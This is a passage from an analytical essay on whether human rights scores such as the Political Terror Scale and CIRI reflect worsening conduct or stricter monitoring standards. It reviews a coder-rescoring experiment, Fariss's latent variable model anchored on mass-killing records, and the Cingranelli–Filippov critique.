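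Arnon and colleagues tested whether the difference between the averages could be due to chance, and got a p-value of 0.37. If coders had not changed, a difference at least this large would turn up in more than a third of such experiments. They concluded that there was no evidence of coder bias and, by elimination, that the bias most likely enters when monitors compile their reports.

### What the changed scores show

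Their test treats the scores from 2006 and 2016 as two unrelated samples, although both sets of scores are for the same 177 reports. If the coders of 2016 had scored different countries, the test would be right to allow for the two averages differing somewhat by luck, because countries range from level 1 to level 5. With the same reports, subtracting each one's old score from its new one removes the differences between countries and leaves only the changes in scoring.

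Arnon and colleagues used a paired test of this kind to compare their oldest and newest classifiers, but didn't publish one for the coders. The paired results below are a new calculation from their counts. The simplest version, a sign test, uses only the 59 reports whose score changed. If the coders had merely been inconsistent, about half of those scores should have risen and half fallen. A split at least as uneven as the observed 38 to 21 would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.036). A paired t-test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives p = 0.018, and both results point towards leniency.

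The paired analysis gives a much narrower range for the change in the average score:

| Test | Change in average | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate samples (published) | −0.11 | −0.34 to 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Paired t-test (new calculation) | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 | 0.018 |

This makes the experiment better evidence against the idea that coders became harsher. The published interval allows for coders being 0.13 of a level harsher after ten years, which would add up to about 0.4 of a level over three decades. The paired interval excludes both an increase in harshness and zero change, so it also undermines the claim that the coders' standard stayed the same.

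The published test had little chance of finding such a small shift. Before running it, Arnon and colleagues estimated that the number of scores they expected to have would give them a 78% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3. A shift of that size would occur if three reports in every ten moved up a level and none moved down. If the true shift was 0.11, the same test would miss it about six times out of seven, so a non-significant result was likely whether or not the coders had changed by that much.

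The paired p-values are probably somewhat too small, because they treat the 177 reports as independent even though only eight people scored them. One or two unusually lenient coders could have pulled down many scores at once. Arnon and colleagues checked for something similar by removing each senior coder's scores in turn, and the average changed little. The evidence for a shift towards leniency is therefore suggestive, and confirming it would take another experiment.

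The coders' consistency is a separate question from the direction of their errors. According to Haschke, two coders who read the same report agree about 80% of the time before any discussion. Final scores should be at least as reliable, since the team has already settled the disagreements, yet only 67% of them matched after ten years. But the correlation between the old and new scores is about 0.86, close to the reliability that Wood and Gibney reported for principal coders working at the same time. That comparison is rough because they don't say which statistic they used. The coders of 2016 ranked countries in nearly the same order as those of 2006, but they placed a fair number of countries on the other side of a cutoff between scores.

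### Why the new scores might be milder

The 2016 coders read the same reports as the 2006 coders, but with the dates removed. Under PTS rules, coders count only abuses from the year the report covers. Without dates, a coder may be unable to tell whether a killing happened that year or ten years earlier. If she leaves out the doubtful cases, or follows the rule that a country gets the milder score when the coder is unsure, her scores will be lower even though her standard is the same. She could also count old abuses as new ones, which would raise her scores. The experiment had no group that scored the 2005 reports with their dates intact, so it can't separate the effect of ten years from the effect of removing the dates.

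More detailed reports may also have changed the coders' standards. If the 2015 reports were more detailed, a 2005 report with three cases of police brutality could seem mild beside a 2015 report with fifteen. Coders who score reports every year might then gradually expect more evidence before they assign a 4. This drift in their standards would partly offset the effect of monitors finding more abuse. This is speculation, but a project could test it by giving some coders only old reports and others a mixture of old and new.

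Some coders could probably still guess the year. A report on Syria that doesn't mention a civil war must be from before 2011, and a report on South Sudan can't be from 2005 because the country didn't exist. A coder who recognised an old report might have judged it by what she remembered of older standards, although coders were told to use the same standard for every report. But most coders said they couldn't tell the two years apart, and the results were similar when Arnon and colleagues repeated the analysis without the countries at level 5, where such clues were most likely.

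### One team and one decade

The experiment compares only the coders of 2006 and 2016, but the disputed scores go back to 1976. Monitors' staffs grew rapidly in the late 1970s and 1980s, and most of the growth in the torture section on Guatemala came between 1991 and 2001. No one has tested whether the coders of 1985 would have agreed with those of 2005, and the reports from those years are the hardest to disguise.

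All three researchers work on the PTS, so they were testing their own project's coders, but they published the counts so others can check the conclusion. The PTS may also be steadier than other projects because its staff changes less. If some of the same people scored the reports in both 2006 and 2016, the experiment is a weaker guide to projects where student coders change often. The experiment also compared only final scores, so it could miss changes in individual coders that cancelled out or disappeared in discussion.

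Mark and colleagues nevertheless cite the study to defend CIRIGHTS, arguing that it shows bias comes from the source material and not from the scorers. The study is reasonable evidence of that for the PTS between 2005 and 2015. It is much weaker evidence for CIRIGHTS, because different people scored it using different rules, and the project changed some of those rules over time.

A little evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions and records when they enter each rating. *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* (Weidmann 2024) uses those times to check whether dramatic recent events affect how experts rate a country's past. The effect is small and appears mainly on questions directly related to the event, which suggests that the news at the time of coding doesn't distort scores much. But a norm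 that changes over thirty years could affect all the experts at once, and it would not show up as a reaction to any particular event.

Arnon and colleagues reach their conclusion about the monitors by elimination, and it is probably right for the decade they studied. They also trained models on the 2015 reports and found that these predicted the 2005 scores poorly, with accuracy falling gradually for each earlier year. The relation between wording and scores therefore changed over the same ten years in which the coders became, if anything, slightly more lenient. The most likely reason is that the reports changed. This doesn't show how much changes in the monitors' standard affected the scores, because the vocabulary of reports can change without affecting any score, and nobody can repeat the monitors' 2005 investigations the way coders can reread the reports. If coders did become more lenient,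 the reports must have become harsher by slightly more than the change in scores indicates.

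## How does a latent variable model separate conduct from the standard?

Rescoring old reports can't correct a change in the reports themselves, so Fariss corrects for it statistically. He treats conduct as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead estimate from several imperfect indicators. Each indicator is a set of labels, such as the PTS scores or a list of genocides. Fariss lets the standard behind some of these labels change from year to year and holds it constant for the others.

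The model belongs to item response theory, a family of methods for scoring educational tests. Suppose a school wants to know whether its pupils are better at maths than its pupils were ten years ago. Average marks won't show this if the exam has become harder. But if both exams share a few questions, and more of today's pupils get them right, today's pupils are probably better. These repeated questions are anchors, meaning items whose standard stays constant. Fariss's model treats countries as the pupils and records of mass killing as the repeated questions.

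### From a level of respect to a label

Fariss uses θ (theta) for each country's level of respect for people's physical integrity in each year. A higher θ means less torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. The scale has no natural unit, and 0 is the average across all countries and years.

Cut points, written α (alpha), divide the scale into labels. CIRI's torture item has three labels (frequent, occasional and none), so it needs two cut points. If the process were perfect, every country below the lower cut point would get "frequent" and every country above the upper one would get "none". In practice monitors miss cases and word their reports differently, so a country can land on the wrong side of a cut point by chance. The model therefore gives each label a probability:

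probability of label k = F(α_k − βθ) − F(α_(k−1) − βθ)

F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), so F(0) is 50%. The same function converts the difference between two reward scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer. The first term is the chance that a country gets label k or a worse one, and the second is the chance that it gets a worse one, so their difference is the chance that it gets exactly k. For the worst label the second term is 0, and for the best label the first term is 1. The formula assumes that labels run from worst to best, as they do in CIRI. A stricter standard therefore raises the cut points on CIRI and lowers them on the PTS, where labels run from best to worst.

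The table gives the chances for CIRI's three torture labels when β is 1.

| Respect θ | Cut points | Frequent | Occasional | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 26.9% | 46.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 | −1 and 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 26.9% | 46.2% | 26.9% |

The country improves by one unit between the first and second rows, and its chance of the best label nearly doubles. In the third row, both cut points have also risen by one unit, so the country's chance of each label is exactly what it was in the first row.

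The slope β (beta) measures how closely an indicator follows respect. If an indicator has two labels and a cut point at θ = 0, a country slightly on the good side, at θ = 0.5, still has a 38% chance of the bad label when the slope is 1. That chance falls to 18% with a slope of 3 and about 1% with a slope of 9. Fariss, in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, draws the curves for these three slopes and notes that the steepest is close to a step. The model estimates each slope from the data, so a noisy indicator gets a low slope and has less influence on the estimate of θ.

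### Improvement or a stricter standard?

In this example, two indicators each have a slope of 1. One is the label "abuse", which coders assign from annual reports, and its cut point in 1985 is 0. The other records severe events such as mass killings, and its cut point is −2 because only governments far down the scale are likely to commit them. In 1985, a country with average respect has a 50% chance of the "abuse" label and an 11.9% chance of being recorded for a severe event. The table shows what these chances would be in 2005 under four histories.

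| What changed by 2005 | Respect θ | Cut point for "abuse" | Chance of "abuse" | Chance of severe event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| Only respect | 0.5 | 0 | 37.8% | 7.6% |
| Only the standard | 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 11.9% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 7.6% |

Someone who has only the "abuse" labels can't tell the first history from the last, because half the countries get the label in both. Adding the severe record gives each history its own pair of percentages. If the "abuse" percentage stays at 50% while the severe percentage falls from 11.9% to 7.6%, respect improved and the standard became stricter by the same amount.

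The signal is small, though. Among 190 average countries, about 14 would appear in the severe record instead of 23. A difference of that size between two single years could easily be chance, so the method needs many years of data.

A model that kept every cut point constant would have to fit both percentages with a single value of θ. In this example the best-fitting value is about 0.12, so the model would recover only a quarter of the true improvement. It would also fit both indicators poorly, predicting 47% for "abuse" and 10.7% for severe events.

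The answer depends on holding the severe item's cut point at −2. If respect and the "abuse" cut point had both stayed at 0, but the people who record mass killings had become more lenient, so that their cut point fell to −2.5, the percentages would again be 50% and 7.6%. More generally, adding 0.5 to every country's θ in 2005, and 0.5 times the slope to every cut point in that year, leaves every probability unchanged. Likewise, adding 5 to every answer's score in a reward model leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. This is a failure of identification, which requires that the data and assumptions allow only one value for the quantity being estimated. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Fariss gets identification by assuming that the cut points for one group of indicators never moved, which his critics dispute.

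### Eight moving indicators and five fixed ones

The 2014 model has thirteen indicators. Eight are standards-based: CIRI's four physical integrity rights, the PTS scores based on Amnesty and State Department reports, and two other torture scales. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway created one of these scales from State Department reports for 1985 to 1999, and the Ill-Treatment and Torture (ITT) project created the other from Amnesty's annual reports, press releases and urgent appeals for 1995 to 2005.

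The other five are event-based data, which record whether a particular event occurred in a country in a given year. Researchers compile them from many sources and revise them as evidence emerges.

| Source | Event | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Harff and Gurr | Massive repression | 1946–1988 |
| World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators | Political executions | 1948–1982 |
| Rummel | Genocide and other mass killing by a government | 1949–1987 |
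| Political Instability Task Force | Genocide, or the attempt to eliminate a political group | 1956–2010 |
| Uppsala Conflict Data Program | Government killing of more than 25 non-combatants | 1989–2010 |

Fariss treats these records as constant because mass killing is easier to identify than torture, and because the compilers can correct an entry, such as the one for Guatemala in 1982, when historians or truth commissions discover more.

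He fits two versions of the model to the same thirteen indicators. The constant standard model, which he developed earlier with Keith Schnakenberg, gives each indicator one set of cut points for the whole period. In the dynamic standard model, the eight standards-based indicators get new cut points every year, while the cut points for the five event-based indicators stay fixed. Based on the years each indicator covers, the eight standards-based indicators have 635 cut points in the dynamic version and 25 in the constant one.

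Within a year, the ranking of countries depends mainly on the standards-based scores, the PTS and CIRI. These scores can distinguish Sweden from Brazil in 2005, but records of mass killing can't if neither government committed any. Moving the cut points doesn't change this ranking, because every country has the same cut points in a given year. Changes in the average level of θ over time depend mainly on the five event-based records, because the yearly cut points can absorb any rise or fall in the average PTS or CIRI score.

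Because all countries share the same cut points each year, the model can correct only for changes in strictness that apply everywhere. If monitors became stricter only with countries that had notorious pasts, as Clark and Sikkink suspect, the extra strictness will appear in the model's estimates as worse conduct in those countries.

### What the model assumes in advance

Nobody observes θ, so the model has to estimate the levels of respect, the cut points and the slopes together. Fariss does this with Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with priors (assumptions, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible).

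For a country's first year, the prior for θ is a bell curve centred on 0, with about two thirds of its values between −1 and 1. For each later year, the bell curve is centred on the country's value in the year before. This random walk makes a large change in one year unlikely unless the labels strongly support it, and it doesn't favour improvement over decline. The parameter σ controls the size of the yearly steps. Fariss allowed σ to be anything from 0 to 1, and the estimate was below 0.05, so the upper limit had no effect.

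He justifies the random walk with an old idea in the field, that repression "radiates an after-life", so a government that has terrorised people needs less violence for some time afterwards. Wood and Gibney explained the Soviet Union's mild scores in the 1980s in a similar way. But this idea only loosely fits a random walk, because it predicts less violence after a terrible year, while a random walk predicts a similar amount. A better reason is that most governments treat people much as they did the year before. Sudden catastrophes are exceptions, and a random walk with small steps gives a low probability to one like Rwanda's collapse in 1994. Its estimate for that year will therefore tend to be too close to those for the surrounding years.

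The yearly cut points follow a random walk too, with much larger steps. They must stay in order, so the cut point between "frequent" and "occasional" never passes the one between "occasional" and "none". Each year's prior is centred on the previous year's cut point, so it does not push the standard towards strictness. The cut points for event-based records have a single broad prior centred on 0.

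The prior for the slopes allows only positive values. Without that restriction, reversing the sign of every θ and every slope would give the same predictions, so high scores could mean either respect or abuse. Fariss also tried priors that allowed negative slopes, and the estimates rarely overlapped zero, so the restriction probably made little difference.

A further assumption, local independence, is harder to accept. Under this assumption, once we know a country's θ, its score on one indicator doesn't help us predict its score on another. But the Hathaway scale and one of the PTS scores come from the same State Department reports, and CIRI's coders read those reports too. If a report is exaggerated, several scores will be wrong together, but the model will treat them as separate evidence and understate the uncertainty in its estimates for individual countries. Fariss estimated versions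 of the model that relax the assumption for indicators in the same country and year, and the average trend followed the same pattern.

A program estimates the model by simulation. It starts from arbitrary values for all the unknowns and repeatedly changes them, visiting combinations in proportion to how well they fit the data and the priors. Fariss ran the simulation twice, for 100,000 rounds each time, and discarded the first half of each run because the arbitrary starting values might still have affected it. A country-year's score is the average of its remaining θ values, and their spread is the uncertainty. A country-year with a missing indicator stays in the analysis, but its spread is wider.

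### The corrected trend

The results cover 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010. In the constant standard model, the yearly average is about level, like the averages of the PTS and CIRI. In the dynamic standard model, it falls until the mid-1970s and then rises. The decline before 1976 is based entirely on yes-or-no records of extreme events, because none of the standards-based scores had begun yet.

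Six of the eight standards-based indicators became stricter: CIRI's scores for torture, killing and disappearance, Hathaway's torture scale, and both PTS scores. A country with the same level of respect for human rights was far more likely to get CIRI's "frequent" torture label in 2010 than a few decades earlier. The standards behind CIRI's political imprisonment score and the ITT torture scale showed no trend. Fariss finds the steady standard for political imprisonment unsurprising because documenting such imprisonment was Amnesty's original mission. The ITT scale covers only eleven years and draws on urgent appeals, which may differ from annual reports.

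He finds these two exceptions encouraging, with some reason, because their cut points were as free to move as those of the other six. A model that turned every flat series into a rising one would have moved them too. The average political imprisonment score improved on CIRI's own scale, and the improvement implied by the event-based records was large enough to explain this without a change of standard. The classifier result for political imprisonment is still a reason for doubt.

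Fariss later updated the model to cover 1946 to 2015 with sixteen indicators. He added two more event-based records and the PTS scores for Human Rights Watch, and he now held the cut points for political imprisonment and the ITT scale constant. Fariss reports that average respect in this version was 0.46 higher from 1990 onwards than before, compared with 0.06 in the constant standard model. He attributes the 0.06 rise to new countries that entered the data late and tended to score well. An increase of 0.46 is almost the size of the improvement in the worked example. On a standard bell curve, it would move a country from the middle to about the 68th percentile. The 95% interval is only 0.45 to 0.47, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the fixed cut points actually changed.

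The largest changes in the updated model are in CIRI's torture score and the State Department version of the PTS. The cut points for the State Department version stopped moving in about 2002. If so, researchers can compare its scores between 2002 and 2015 with little correction. This would also suggest that much of the change the classifier tests found after 2005 was only new vocabulary.

Fariss also splits the trend by type of government. Both democracies and non-democracies improve if the model lets the standard change, but neither does if the standard is held constant. In the constant-standard version, respect for human rights in democracies has declined since the early 1980s. Fariss finds this decline hard to believe. But it is plausible, because many countries became democracies after 1980, and those that still had violent police forces would lower the average even if no individual democracy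 got worse. Following only the countries that were already democracies in 1980 would be a fairer test.

### Which version fits better?

Fariss compares the two versions of the 2014 model with the deviance information criterion (DIC), a statistic that falls when a model fits the data more closely and rises as the model becomes more complex. Lower is better, and a gap of more than 5 or 10 is usually considered substantial. The DIC is 53,706 for the dynamic standard model and 55,027 for the constant one. Fariss describes the gap as "several thousand", but it is 1,321, which is still far above the usual threshold, even after the penalty for some 600 extra cut points.

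In a second test, he had each version predict the labels it had been fitted to, thousands of times, and counted how often the dynamic version came at least as close as the constant one. The dynamic version did better overall, especially on the event-based records. As the worked example shows, this is because with constant cut points, the flat scores from annual reports hold down the estimate of θ, so the model predicts more mass killing in later years than the records contain.

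Both tests are good evidence that the two groups of indicators diverged, but neither can show which group changed. A model with constant cut points for the PTS and CIRI, and changing ones for the records of mass killing, would also let the groups diverge and might fit about as well. Fariss rejects this alternative because it would require the compilers of the event data to have used an increasingly loose definition of repression. He thinks this is unlikely, since they update their records and concentrate on extreme cases. The case for a stricter standard therefore combines a statistical finding with a historical judgement about who changed.

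### Ratifying the Convention against Torture

The correction can reverse a research finding. Several studies had found that countries that ratify the UN Convention against Torture respect physical integrity less than countries that don't. Some scholars concluded that abusive governments use the treaty as cover, and others developed theories of why dictatorships would sign.

A changing standard could produce this result without any such behaviour. Countries began to ratify in the 1980s, and the number of members kept growing, so ratified country-years are mostly recent. If recent years are also judged by a stricter standard, the ratifiers will look worse than they are. For example, if a country's respect for human rights rises by 0.3 after it ratifies, but the stricter standard lowers its apparent score by 0.4, it will seem to have got worse by 0.1.

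Fariss ran the same regression twice, first with θ from the constant standard model and then with θ from the dynamic one, controlling for democracy, income per person, population and the country's θ in the previous year. The coefficient for ratification was negative in the first regression, as in the earlier studies, and positive in the second.

The two coefficients clearly differ (p < 0.004), but the evidence that the new one is above zero is much weaker (p < 0.098). Fariss calls the new coefficient statistically significant, though it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. So the choice of scores affects the result, and the old negative finding looks unreliable, but this regression alone is weak evidence of a positive relationship.

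Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, later extended the analysis to UN human rights treaties more generally and also found that ratification is associated with greater respect for rights across a variety of measures and model specifications. This finding depends on the same corrected scores, so it shares any error in the anchors. The positive relationship does not show that treaties improve respect for rights, because governments that already respect rights may be more willing to ratify. Fariss says that his regressions were not designed to separate this from an effect of the treaty.

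Researchers could reduce the problem without a latent variable model by comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers only within the same year. A standard that rises equally for everyone would largely cancel out of such comparisons. They can answer questions about differences between countries, but they can't show whether the world as a whole improved, because they also remove any progress that all countries shared.

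### The scores now available

The current scores come from Fariss, Kenwick and Reuning (2020), *Estimating One-Sided-Killings From A Robust Measurement Model Of Human Rights*. Governments hide killings and destroy evidence, so counts of the dead are uncertain. Earlier models reduced each count to a yes or a no. The 2020 model accounts for the uncertainty in the counts and estimates both θ and the probability that a government killed non-combatants in a given year.

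Our World in Data republishes these scores for 1946 to 2019. It last updated them in March 2022, and an archived copy of its *Physical Integrity Rights Score* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the series still ended in 2019. Its *Physical integrity rights score, 1946 to 2019* explains that a large positive score means abuses are rare "relative to other countries and years", so a country can have a positive score and still torture people. Because the model estimates all years together, new data can change the score for 1985, so researchers shouldn't combine scores from different releases.

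The corrected series ends in 2019, five years before the uncorrected Political Terror Scale, so it does not cover the State Department's shortened reports for 2024. If researchers extend it, the yearly cut points could correct for a general increase in leniency at the State Department, because the Amnesty and Human Rights Watch scores for the same countries would not have moved with it. But the cut points are shared across countries, so they could not correct for leniency shown only to governments that the administration favoured, and those countries would appear to have improved.

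## Does the corrected trend rest on sound anchors?

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), Cingranelli and Filippov challenged the assumption behind the corrected trend, which is that the cut points for records of mass killing stayed the same while the standard behind the annual reports became stricter. David Cingranelli co-founded CIRI and Mikhail Filippov helps direct its successor, so they were also defending scores that Fariss considers unreliable over time. Fariss replied in 2019.

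### Random numbers in place of torture scores

Cingranelli and Filippov kept the five records of mass killing in the 2014 model and replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, including every CIRI and PTS score, with random numbers. When they ran the model again, they got what they call an identical improving trend.

In *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov describe several ways they drew the numbers. In one version, every possible value was equally likely, so Sweden and Guatemala each had a one-in-three chance of getting any given CIRI torture score. In another, the values had the same frequencies as in each country's real record, so a country that CIRI usually scored badly still got mostly bad scores, but in random years. Every method produced a similar rise. Many individual countries also had similar trends when the model used only the five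 records of mass killing.

This result follows from how the model works, so it is less damaging than it looks. The yearly cut points absorb any movement in the average of the standards-based scores, whether the scores are real or random. Suppose a school's maths exam shares five questions with its exam from ten years ago, and someone replaces the marks on all the other questions with dice rolls. The school can still compare the two groups of pupils on the five shared questions, but replacing the other marks doesn't test whether those five measure maths well.

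The experiment shows that the direction of the corrected average comes from five records that don't measure torture. Readers could easily mistake the average for the combined result of thirteen sources, including decades of reports on torture.

Cingranelli and Filippov also say that the model "heavily weighted" rare mass killings. Fariss objects that an indicator's weight is its slope, and that the event-based indicators have nearly the same slopes whether or not the standard can change. He also found that the gap in average θ between country-years with the best and worst labels on each indicator was almost the same in every version of the model. He is right about the slopes, but Cingranelli and Filippov's complaint makes sense if it is about influence on the trend. Mass killing has nearly all of that influence because Fariss fixed its cut points and left the others free to vary.

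### When every cut point can move

Cingranelli and Filippov then let the cut points for mass killing change every year as well, and the improvement disappeared. They describe this as relaxing Fariss's assumptions so that all indicators could have a similar effect on the scores.

Fariss replies that this version of the model couldn't have detected a worldwide improvement even if there had been one. Without a fixed cut point, the data fit a worldwide improvement and a more lenient standard equally well, so the result depends on the prior. In this version, the prior centres the countries on 0 in every year, so the average would stay level even if governments everywhere tortured and killed far fewer people.

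Fariss demonstrated this with a simulation in which he knew the true trend. He generated data for 30 units, which stood in for countries, over 10 periods, with 5 yes-or-no items. When he held one item's cut point constant, the model recovered the trend. When he let all five cut points change, the model forced the average in every period to zero.

When every cut point can move, average respect in the real data is 0.05 higher from 1990 onwards than before, almost the same rise as in the constant standard model. Fariss calls the similarity between the two flat trends a coincidence. The constant standard trend is flat because the PTS and CIRI averages are roughly flat, while the other is flat because of its prior. The critics' second result is therefore not evidence of stagnation. They can still cite the constant standard model, but it assumes that the standard never changed.

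The simulation shows that a sound anchor is enough to recover a trend, but it can't show that mass killing is a sound anchor for torture. Fariss generated the data so that one item was constant and all five measured the same underlying trait. With real data, nobody can guarantee that lists of genocides have been constant since 1949.

Fariss also says that his critics focused on how academics code published reports, while his theory concerns how monitors produce them. The critics' side does accept that the early reports were poor. Binghamton University, where both critics work, says the State Department published its first report in 1974 but supplied no trustworthy data until 1981, the year CIRI's scores begin.

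### Why Myanmar affects Denmark's score

Cingranelli and Filippov ask why mass killing in Myanmar should affect the score of a country such as Denmark. Fariss replies that researchers need evidence about both countries with massive repression and countries without it to tell the two apart. That explains why Myanmar and Denmark can share a scale, but not why Denmark's score should rise between 1985 and 2005 because governments elsewhere killed fewer people.

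The rise comes from combining two kinds of information. The PTS and CIRI scores for a given year show roughly how far Denmark is above the worst governments, and the records of mass killing show where those governments fall on the scale. If the estimates for the worst governments rise by half a unit and Denmark's lead stays the same, Denmark's estimate also rises by half a unit, even if its police behave as before.

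The records of mass killing contain almost no direct information about countries like Denmark. In the earlier worked example, where the severe item had a slope of 1 and a cut point of −2, a country at θ = 2 has a 1.8% chance of a severe event in a given year. If it improves to 2.5, the chance falls to 1.1%. Across fifty such countries, that means about one fewer event every three years. With a steeper slope, there would be almost no events to compare.

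The worst governments also couldn't have produced the rise in the average by themselves. The average rises by 0.46 in the corrected model. If only the worst 1% of cases had improved, each would have had to rise by 46 units, but the scores in Fariss's charts run only from −3 to 4. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from countries that had no mass killings in either period.

In an earlier critique, Cingranelli and Filippov called this improper extrapolation. Fariss rejects the term because an extrapolation predicts a value for a time without data, while every country-year in his model has at least one indicator. He is right by that definition, but in the 2014 model the most informative indicators for Denmark all have moving cut points, so they provide no basis for comparing Denmark in 2005 with Denmark in 1985.

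### Do massacres and torture decline together?

The model can raise Denmark's score in this way only if all physical integrity abuses lie on one dimension. With a single θ, a government that becomes less likely to commit massacres also becomes less likely to torture. Cingranelli and Filippov question this assumption, and I think this is their best objection.

Governments might have committed fewer massacres in 2005 than in 1985 but tortured just as many prisoners, while monitors kept the same standard. With the numbers from the earlier example, the chance of a severe event would fall from 11.9% to 7.6%, and the chance of an "abuse" label would stay at 50%. A half-unit improvement in all abuses would produce the same percentages if the standard became stricter by the same amount. Fariss's model cannot represent a fall in massacres alone, so its estimates would show that respect improved and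 the standard rose, even though torture had not declined and the standard had not changed.

Governments that massacre people usually torture people too, so a single scale ranks countries fairly well. But a correlation across countries doesn't have to hold over time. Taller people weigh more on average, for example, but a population can get heavier without getting taller.

There are reasons to expect massacres to decline more than torture. A government that has destroyed its opposition may have little need to kill more people, but its police can go on beating suspects. In Brazil, the state had stopped killing political opponents by 1985, but police violence against the poor continued. A government that wants foreign approval also has more reason to give up massacres, which are hard to hide, than beatings in police cells. But courts and a free press restrain both kinds of abuse, so the spread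 of democracy should have reduced torture as well.

According to Fariss, the yearly averages of CIRI's four scores from 1981 to 2011 show improvement for political imprisonment and disappearance and no trend for killing. Only torture seems to have gotten worse. If all four scores measure the same thing, the standard for torture must have risen the most, which fits the idea that monitors began to count more acts as torture. But we can't tell from the averages whether they do, and if they don't, torture may really have increased while disappearances fell.

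The critics later took a less pessimistic view. *Path dependence and human rights improvement* (Cingranelli and Filippov, 2020) divides the world into a minority of countries where human rights are improving and a majority where they are not. The improving countries are also getting better in many other ways. If the majority stayed the same, the world average would still rise a little, so this view is compatible with some global progress. But it conflicts with a correction that raises Denmark's and Myanmar's scores together.

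### Are the records of mass killing equally complete?

Even if one dimension is enough, the anchors work only if the compilers missed about the same share of mass killings in every decade. Suppose 190 average countries had about 23 mass killings in 1985 and again in 2005. If the compilers found all 23 in 1985 but only 14 or 15 in 2005, the recorded count would fall as much as it would after a half-unit improvement. Missing more than a third of the recent cases seems unlikely for genocides, but it is easier to imagine for the Uppsala record, which includes governments that killed a few dozen people.

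Recent killings have had less time to come to light. Guatemala's truth commission published its findings in 1999, about sixteen years after the worst of the violence. Fariss trusts the records because their compilers can correct old entries as evidence emerges, but the record for 1985 has been open to correction for twenty years longer than the record for 2005.

Better news coverage would have the opposite effect. The *New York Times* was a main source for Rummel's list of mass killings and for the World Handbook's list of political executions, and it presumably had few reporters in much of Africa and Asia in the 1950s. The Uppsala project, which starts in 1989, uses several international news agencies and reports from the UN, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. If compilers now find cases that their predecessors would have missed, the true decline in mass killing is larger than the recorded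 one. I find this more plausible than a large gap in the recent records, so incomplete records probably lead Fariss to underestimate the improvement.

Uneven coverage may help explain why the United States scores poorly for 1953. Cingranelli and Filippov chart its scores beside those of Mongolia, Afghanistan and apartheid South Africa, and call the trends non-intuitive. Fariss traces the low 1953 score to two of the event-based records, which include political killings in the South in the 1950s and 1960s and the execution of two Soviet spies in 1953. He says these were serious events, but accepts that a free press may have made them more visible than similar events elsewhere. The anchors, too, can therefore be affected by how much information is available. After he added two more event-based records, the United States still scored poorly for 1953, but the result was less surprising.

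Another weakness is that three of the five records in the 2014 model end between 1982 and 1988, and the Uppsala record begins only in 1989. The Uppsala record can show whether killing fell between 1989 and 2010, but not whether there was less of it in 1995 than in 1985. For that comparison, the model relies on the Political Instability Task Force's list of genocides, the only one of the five that covers both years, and on its assumption that a country's respect for rights changes little from one year to the next. Fariss's later version is stronger here because one of its new records, by Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino, lists mass killings from 1946 to 2015.

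Cingranelli and Filippov don't dispute that recorded mass killing has declined, and their appendix charts the decline. One of the charts exaggerates it by adding the five records together, even though four of them cover 1956 to 1982 and only two cover the years after 1988. Fariss's model avoids this error because it treats a year that a record doesn't cover as missing, not as a year without killings.

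### Scores that rise while killing stays level

The critics also extended the model to 2050. They repeated one decade's mass killings in every later decade and filled in the lesser abuses with random numbers.

| Decade repeated until 2050 | Trend in the scores after 2010 |
|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | No improvement |
| 1991–2000 | Steady improvement |
| 2001–2010 | Strong improvement |

Cingranelli and Filippov conclude that future torture and imprisonment would hardly affect the trend, which repeats the random-number result. But in all three of the table's projections, killing stays at the same level from decade to decade, and in two of them the scores keep rising. If the scores measured conduct, they should level off once conduct does.

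The likely cause is the model's random walk. When mass killing becomes much rarer within a few years, the model spreads the improvement over a longer period, so part of it can appear after mass killing has stopped declining. This would make the timing of the corrected trend less reliable than its direction.

*Exploring the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models* (Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss, 2019) proposes a "robust" version of these models that still links neighbouring years but allows for sudden changes. That should help with cases like Rwanda in 1994, but not with deciding which indicators should serve as anchors.

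### Anchors other than mass killing

The random-number experiment used the 2014 model, in which every anchor was a record of killing. Fariss's 2019 version also holds constant the cut points for political imprisonment and the ITT torture scale. Political imprisonment is a much more useful anchor than killing for countries like Denmark, because governments that would never commit a massacre still differ in whether they jail their critics. The ITT scale measures torture, but only for 1995 to 2005.

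However, the classifier tests suggest that the standard for political imprisonment also changed. If it became stricter, the true improvement in imprisonment is larger than CIRI's scores show, and Fariss's correction is too small. If it became more lenient, the correction is too large, and if only the vocabulary changed, the correction is unaffected. The tests don't show which of these happened, so political imprisonment is a doubtful anchor, even though the error may well lead Fariss to understate the improvement in human rights.

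Someone choosing anchors by the classifier tests would pick CIRI's scores for killing and disappearance, where the age of the training data made little difference. But the two scores show different trends. The average for killing was flat from 1981 to 2011, which suggests stagnation, while the average for disappearance improved. Both may also contain information effects that a classifier can't detect. If monitors discover more killings and describe them in the same words as before, the relation between scores and conduct changes even though the same words still receive the same scores.

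Fariss also tested which standards-based indicators flatten the trend, and found that the torture scores and the State Department version of the PTS were responsible. If only these scores hid an improvement, the others needn't be thrown out. The finding also makes the meaning of "torture" more important, because monitors' definitions could change most easily for torture and mass killing is least informative about it.

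Fariss compared his scores with expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which provide a check from outside the annual reports. An expert who rates 1985 and 2005 at the same sitting can apply one standard to both, which a monitor writing in 1985 could not do. V-Dem also asks about torture and political killing separately, so its torture ratings don't have to be inferred from massacres. But the experts may have learned about the 1980s from the same monitors, and they may assume that a country that became democratic also stopped torturing people. Agreement with V-Dem therefore supports the claim that practices improved, but it isn't independent proof.

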